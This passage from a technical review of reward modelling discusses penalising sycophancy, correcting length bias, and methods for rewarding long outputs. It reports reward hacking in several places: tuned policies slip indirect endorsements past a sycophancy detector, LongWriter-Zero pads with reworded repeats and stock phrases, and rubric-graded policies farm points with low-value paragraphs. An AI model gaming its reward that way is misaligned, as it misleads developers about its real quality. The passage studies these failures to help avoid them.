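To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which users hold false beliefs and which answers endorse those beliefs. An AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity could detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues think the main difficulty is keeping the detector reliable under optimisation. An answer can endorse a belief through what it includes, without stating agreement, and a detector may not be able to tell a soft endorsement from neutrality.

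A small change to the Sydney example shows how much this matters. Suppose the detector catches two thirds of the agreeing answers and misses the rest, which endorse the mistake only indirectly. It then reports 20% agreement at the start, when the true figure is 30%. The penalty of 1 applies only to the answers it catches:

| Pressure ($k$) | Agreement according to the detector | True agreement |
|---|---|---|
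| Before tuning | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 17% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 76% |

As the pressure increases, the problem gets worse even though its measured level falls almost to zero. This happens because indirect endorsements keep their full reward, and it doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive. A developer can catch the failure by having people, or a second detector not used in training, check samples from the tuned policy.

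### Penalties and training data that researchers have tried

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a penalty on agreement in 2024. Their penalty used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, trained to detect sycophancy. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N then selected less sycophantic answers. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), presents the method as a general way to reduce unwanted behaviour that RLHF does not discourage enough.

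Such a penalty is closely related to removing a direction from a reward model, which Fein and colleagues tried. If the probe reads the same internal representation $h$ that determines the reward, along a direction $p$ of length one, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda\,(p \cdot h)$$

Setting $\lambda$ equal to $w \cdot p$, the direction's existing effect on the reward, removes the direction. A larger $\lambda$ makes the reward model favour disagreement. Fein and colleagues found that removing the direction led one reward model to reject answers from users who were right, so a probe penalty also needs testing on users who are right.

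Best-of-N is also an easy test of a detector. It selects among answers the policy would have written anyway, so the policy cannot learn phrasing that the detector misses. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over many updates, which can make such phrasing more common.

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), from Google, changes the examples a model learns from. The researchers took claims with known answers and added a user's opinion of each one. Whether the user agreed with a claim had no bearing on whether it was true, so the model could do well only by ignoring the opinion. They left out claims that the model judged wrongly even without an opinion, since those examples might only have taught it to guess. Fine-tuning on the rest made the model less likely to follow users' opinions on new questions.

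This method needs no detector during tuning, and it includes users who are right. But it relies on claims with clear answers, and the model responds by choosing an option. It therefore suits factual sycophancy better than advice, where a model can validate a questionable plan without saying anything false.

Shapira and colleagues suggest another alternative, which is to take feedback from explicit rules or other models so that the reward doesn't inherit human raters' biases. This could backfire unless the rules address sycophancy directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested favoured sycophantic answers far more than people did.

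Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort*, reports that one team has reduced chatbots' tendency to approve of whatever the user writes, which includes calling any question "excellent". An opening compliment is among the easiest forms of flattery to notice, and a model could drop it and still accept a false premise. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and this would be more useful if the tests covered both compliments and the acceptance of false premises.

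### Models that contradict users who are right

A penalty on agreement can make a model contrarian if it also applies to correct users. Suppose that a user correctly states that Canberra is the capital, and 90% of the starting model's answers agree. As in the Sydney example, agreement earns 1, disagreement earns 0 and $k$ is 1. The table shows what happens when a developer applies the same penalty whether or not the user is right:

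| Penalty on agreement | Agreement with the false belief | Agreement with the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 96% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 5% | 55% |

The penalty of 1 does little harm because it only returns both figures to their starting levels. The penalty of 3 nearly eliminates sycophancy, but the model then contradicts a correct user almost half the time.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues restricts the penalty to false beliefs, which avoids the problem in theory. In practice, the developer has to know which beliefs are false. This is easy for trivia questions with an answer key but much harder for a business plan or a family dispute, where reasonable people may disagree and there may be no false belief to correct.

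Over-correction can also make the model cold towards users who need sympathy along with a correction. This could happen if the detector responds to warmth as well as agreement, because the penalty would then discourage both. The risk is realistic because the sycophancy direction that Yang and colleagues found may partly measure a friendly tone.

### Using corrections on long answers

The length corrections in these trials were developed on answers of at most a few hundred tokens, and some would behave very differently on reports. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a value Park and colleagues used for conversations, the length term in DPO is 10 when people prefer a report that is 1,000 tokens longer than its rival. That term alone gives the longer report a 99.995% probability of being preferred, so the policy learns almost nothing from the pair, even if people chose the report for its analysis. If they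 prefer the shorter report, the pair gets nearly the maximum weight in training.

A developer could choose a smaller $\alpha$ for reports, but one value would still have to suit both a two-sentence reply and a ten-page document. Basing the term on the ratio of the two lengths, as Arena does in its rankings, would avoid much of this problem. Park and colleagues did not test a ratio-based term.

ODIN, product of experts and FiMi-RM use their estimate of length bias only during training, and the corrected reward model then scores answers without it. A reward model that has learned to ignore the difference between 50 and 200 tokens may still favour a 5,000-token answer over a 3,000-token one, because its training included no answers that long.

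A correction applied during scoring is easier to adapt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the bias in an answer's reward from the rewards and lengths of answers of similar length, without retraining the reward model. A developer could apply the same method to a large set of reports without new human labels. But if the better reports are also longer, the method could remove some of the reward for their quality.

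Agreement bias is harder still to correct in a report, because the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive treats each answer as either agreeing or correcting, and a report can do both. It might say on the first page that the user's market estimate is far too high, then use that estimate in a forecast six pages later. A detector that looks for an explicit correction would pass this report, so it would also need to check whether later calculations still depend on the false figure.

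## Trials of methods for rewarding long outputs

The remedies for length and agreement bias adjust a reward that a model learned mostly from short answers. Developers can also try to reward long text directly by splitting a task into parts that people can judge, collecting comparisons of longer material, or having AI models grade long drafts. Most of these methods improved results on their own tests, but several take long inputs and produce short answers. The two that train models to write thousands of words depend heavily on AI judges.

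### Summarising books in parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so the team designed a training method that didn't require anyone to read a whole book.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. After about two more rounds, a single summary of at most 384 tokens covered the whole book. At each step, the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the story.

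Labellers wrote or compared summaries at a single step, which took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. The rest of the training followed the method of Stiennon and colleagues.

To prevent length bias, the team also asked labellers to treat each summary's length as a budget. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labellers had to decide which had used its tokens better. The team found that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. This precaution is easy to take, though it may work less well when judges can't read both texts in full.

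To test the model, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

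Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The model also made errors on passages whose meaning depended on context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Labellers at the next step judged a summary only against the summaries it combined, so one that repeated the mistake would have looked accurate to them. A theme built from many small hints could also be lost, because each hint was too minor to include in its chapter's summary.

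Errors accumulated from step to step, and summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries of parts. If each of four rounds of summarizing kept 90% of the important content, for example, the final summary would keep about 66%.

One result supports transfer from short tasks to longer ones. Models trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first step of combining them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every step. But the steps were very similar, and even the final summary had at most about 250 words, so the experiment shows how people can supervise work on a long input rather than a long output. People judging a long report in parts would also have to check whether its sections agree with each other and support its conclusion, which they can't do one section at a time.

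### Rewards for single sentences

A reward for the whole text doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the errors in each answer instead of choosing between answers. The researchers then trained three reward models. The first scored parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, the second scored sentences for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. Leaving aside the usual penalty for drift, the total reward was

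$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} R_k(x, y, j)$$

where $k$ is the type of error, $w_k$ its weight and $L_k$ the number of segments that reward model scores. The policy receives each reward at the end of the segment it applies to. In the paper's illustration, an answer wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second +0.5. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, so PPO has less information about which sentence to change.

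Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. They agreed more about each type of error than about overall preferences. The policy trained with the separate rewards made fewer errors of all three types than one trained on ordinary preferences, in both human and automatic evaluations.

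A second experiment, on toxic language, isolates the effect of timing. An automatic detector scored the text after every sentence, and the reward for sentence $j$ was the drop in toxicity from $T_{j-1}$ to $T_j$. These rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (T_{j-1} - T_j) = T_0 - T_n$$

The comparison model received a single reward of $1 - T_n$ at the end. The sentence rewards add up to the same amount, apart from a constant that the policy can't change, so they mainly gave the same information earlier. Average toxicity, measured on the most toxic of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

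Both experiments used very short texts. The reference answers in the question-answering experiment averaged about 65 words, and the toxicity experiment generated at most 48 tokens. Locating errors should matter more in a 200-sentence report, but adding up rewards over that many sentences could also create a new length bias. If a typical relevant and accurate sentence earns 0.8, the policy can raise its total by writing more such sentences. The toxicity reward avoids this because its total depends only on the start and end of the text. For reports, a developer could reduce the bias by setting the reward for an unremarkable sentence close to zero.

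AI judges could supply rewards for longer text. *Time to REFLECT* found that scoring passage by passage helped these judges overall but made some faults harder to notice.

### Comparisons built for longer tasks

In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set, 33,000 preference pairs, for what they call open-ended, long-context generation, but the answers are not long. The tasks were to answer questions from web pages in a few sentences, describe restaurants from structured data, and summarise BBC articles.

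Twelve language models wrote the answers, and OpenAI's o3 chose the better one in each pair by a majority of three judgements. It judged them on invented content, completeness, verbosity and, for the web questions, citations. o3 agreed with the majority of three people trained in journalism on 81% of a sample of 300 pairs.

A reward model trained on these pairs matched o3's choices on 85.9% of new pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best of eight existing reward models. People agreed with o3 on only 81% of the sample, so the new model may have learned some preferences specific to o3 as well as what people want.

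Zhang and colleagues then tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. The policy tuned with the new reward model beat the original on 87.7% of prompts, as judged by o3, compared with 71.9% for the policy tuned with the best existing reward model. This comparison favours the new reward model because o3 also labelled that model's training data.

Adding the new pairs to 50,000 general ones raised a reward model's score on the *OpenGenAlign* test from 74.0% to 86.0%. Its score on the original RewardBench also rose, from 85.4% to 86.1%. A developer could therefore add specialised comparisons without losing accuracy on ordinary chat, though these results don't show how many comparisons of long reports would be enough.

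Lv and colleagues describe expert comparisons of research reports, which are much closer to what long-form training needs but far more expensive to produce.

### Whether a few expensive judgements would be enough

A developer may not need many long comparisons if the reward model has already learned most of what it needs from short answers. If 1,000 long examples were enough, a $2 million budget would allow $2,000 for each, which would pay for ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time at $200 an hour. That is about twelve times as long as experts took to rank three reports for the Allen Institute, so the engineer could check sources and calculations instead of skimming.

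A related proposal combines hundreds of thousands of cheap labels with about 1,000 very good ones. The reward model first learns from the cheap labels, then learns a correction from the good ones:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{cheap}}(x,y) + d(x,y)$$

The correction $d$ predicts how the careful judgement will differ from the quick one. Time need not be a major obstacle either, since 100 skilled employees could produce 1,000 labels in 50 working days, even if each label took one employee five days.

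The proposal is most plausible if the cheap labels are wrong in a simple way. If their only fault is that they favour longer reports, a developer could use 1,000 careful comparisons to estimate how often the longer report should win, to within about three percentage points. The developer might need many more comparisons if the cheap labels miss different problems in each subject, such as a flawed legal argument in one report and a misused statistic in another. Tuning also changes the reports, so judgements of early drafts may be a poor guide to the odd reports that strong optimisation produces.

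No published experiment seems to have tested this argument on long answers. The closest is by Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, who studied questions with two possible answers. A small language model supplied cheap, less accurate labels at a notional 10 cents each, while accurate labels cost $1. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

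| Budget | Accuracy with the best mix | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mixing cheap and accurate labels helped at moderate budgets. With $257, the best result came from buying nine cheap labels for every accurate one, which split the money about evenly between the two kinds. Larger models also needed fewer accurate labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 accurate labels were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's ability, while even 1,024 did not reliably do the same for the 8B model.

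These results make it more plausible that a strong model could learn from a few good judgements. But the cheap and accurate labels in this experiment covered the same kind of question, whereas the cheap labels in the argument about long text cover short answers. The reward model would therefore have to adapt to a different kind of text as well as to better labels. Mallen and Belrose expect further difficulties when a model has to write freely instead of choosing between two answers.

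### Reusing a reward model for short text

*S2L-RM* (short-to-long reward modelling) is a less compute-intensive method for tasks with long source documents. It first checks the facts in each answer against a reference answer and discards answers that differ too much. An ordinary reward model then scores the rest, given only a short version of the request, the reference and the answer. This removes most of the long context before scoring, whereas LongRM retrains the reward model on long contexts. The developers of S2L-RM describe their experiments as preliminary.

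The method depends on a good reference answer, and it shortens only the input. If the answer is a ten-page report, the reward model still has to score all ten pages.

In *LongReward* (2024), an AI judge checks an answer's completeness by extracting the relevant information from each part of the source document, then comparing the answer with everything it extracted. Models tuned with DPO on the judge's scores did 4.9% and 5.5% better on tasks with long inputs than models with only supervised training. A similar procedure might help a judge check whether a report left out something important, but these results come from tasks with long inputs rather than long answers.

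### Training models to write at length

Two projects from 2025 used reinforcement learning on texts of up to 10,000 tokens or more. They treated length in opposite ways.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, rewarded it directly. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model without chat training, and first trained it further on books, reports and other long texts. They then tuned it with GRPO on requests for writing, using three rewards of equal weight. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the writing. A second reward covered format and penalised repetition. For the third, a language model predicted a suitable range of lengths for each request, from $L_{\text{low}}$ to $L_{\text{high}}$ words, and a text with $\ell$ words earned

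$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \ell / L_{\text{low}} & \text{if } \ell < L_{\text{low}} \\ 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{low}} \le \ell \le L_{\text{high}} \\ \dfrac{L_{\max} - \ell}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{high}}} & \text{if } \ell > L_{\text{high}} \end{cases}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length at which this reward reaches zero. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so a draft of 1,350 words earns 0.5. Extra words stop earning length reward once the text reaches the range, and cost reward if it goes beyond it. The policy can still gain by padding a text that has too little to say, particularly if the predicted range is too high.

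During training, the model inserted slightly reworded copies of earlier passages to reach the required length, despite the penalty for repetition. It also learned to use stock openings such as "Early morning..." and to add sophisticated terms that the writing reward model scored highly. Better detection of repetition reduced the most common of these behaviours but didn't eliminate them. The training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made such behaviours easier to learn. The writing reward also didn't check facts in any detail, which is a serious gap for reports.

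Nevertheless, the final model scored 1447 on Arena-Write, which rates models by their wins in paired comparisons, while a model given supervised training from the same starting point scored 971. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers had also used to build their writing reward model, so the judge and the reward model may share some biases.

Human judgements are less exposed to that problem. Three annotators compared *LongWriter-Zero*'s answers with those of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They preferred *LongWriter-Zero* overall, though its win rate was somewhat lower than under an AI judge, GPT-4.1, because the annotators declared more ties.

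Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, did not explicitly reward length. They started from smaller models that already had supervised training in writing. An AI judge, Qwen-Plus, compared each new text with a reference text written by a language model, and gave the new text 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge was instructed to ignore length and to count severe repetition as a loss. The instruction to ignore length makes padding a less obvious way to earn reward, though a judge may not always follow it.

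The researchers also raised the difficulty gradually. Each request had several references, ordered by quality, and the policy moved on to a better one once it beat the current one. With this schedule, its score on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, rose from 83.7 to 87.2. Further supervised training on the reference texts instead raised it only to 84.2. When training used only the best reference from the start, the policy almost never won and had little to learn from, and its score fell to 82.5.

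Annotators compared texts for 100 requests and chose those from the reinforcement-trained models more often than those from the best supervised models. In a separate check, the judge used in place of people during training matched human choices 75% of the time.

Training on long outputs also helped with long inputs. On LongBench v2, which asks questions about very long documents, models trained this way scored about four points higher than the supervised models. This unexpected transfer suggests that handling long inputs and writing long outputs require some of the same skills.

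The two papers disagree about how good *LongWriter-Zero* is. Its developers report a WritingBench score of 8.69 out of 10 for it and 8.16 for GPT-4o. Lei and colleagues report 82.9 out of 100 for *LongWriter-Zero* and 83.4 for GPT-4o, which puts GPT-4o slightly ahead. They also found *LongWriter-Zero* well behind their own models on creative writing, even before those models had reinforcement learning. Differences in model version or test setup could explain the disagreement, but it is a good reason not to rely on a small lead on one automatic test.

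### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric gives a long text several chances to earn or lose points. If $s_i$ is 1 when the text meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of points, the reward is

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

with negative points for errors. An AI judge can check each criterion separately, so nobody has to compare two whole reports. A developer can also see which criteria improved during training, which a single preference score doesn't reveal.

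A policy can gain points by adding material of little value, a problem Mahmoud and colleagues encountered with medical questions. If an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 5% chance of triggering a 5-point penalty, it adds 0.75 points on average. The policy therefore gains by including such paragraphs, even though most of them earn nothing.

More penalties would help only with faults that the rubric's writer had foreseen. A criterion for concision could discourage padding in general, but the judge would then have to decide how much detail a report needs, a hard question that the checklist was supposed to avoid. Ties are also a problem, because the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group whose answers all get the same total score, and ties were common when lawyers graded legal drafts on rubrics.

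*Writing-RL* offers some evidence that comparison can work better than separate scores. Tuning raised the WritingBench score from 83.7 to 84.5 when an AI judge graded each text on several dimensions without a reference, and to 87.0 when the judge compared the text with a reference. For part of the training data, the judge received criteria written for the request but still gave one overall verdict, so the criteria guided the judgment without letting the policy earn points for each one separately.

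Lv and colleagues learn the criteria for each research question from people's preferences between reports. The criteria can then reflect what experts cared about in real reports instead of what a rubric's writer expected to matter. They could also inherit the experts' biases. If experts tended to choose the longer report, a learned rubric might reward length under the label "comprehensive coverage".
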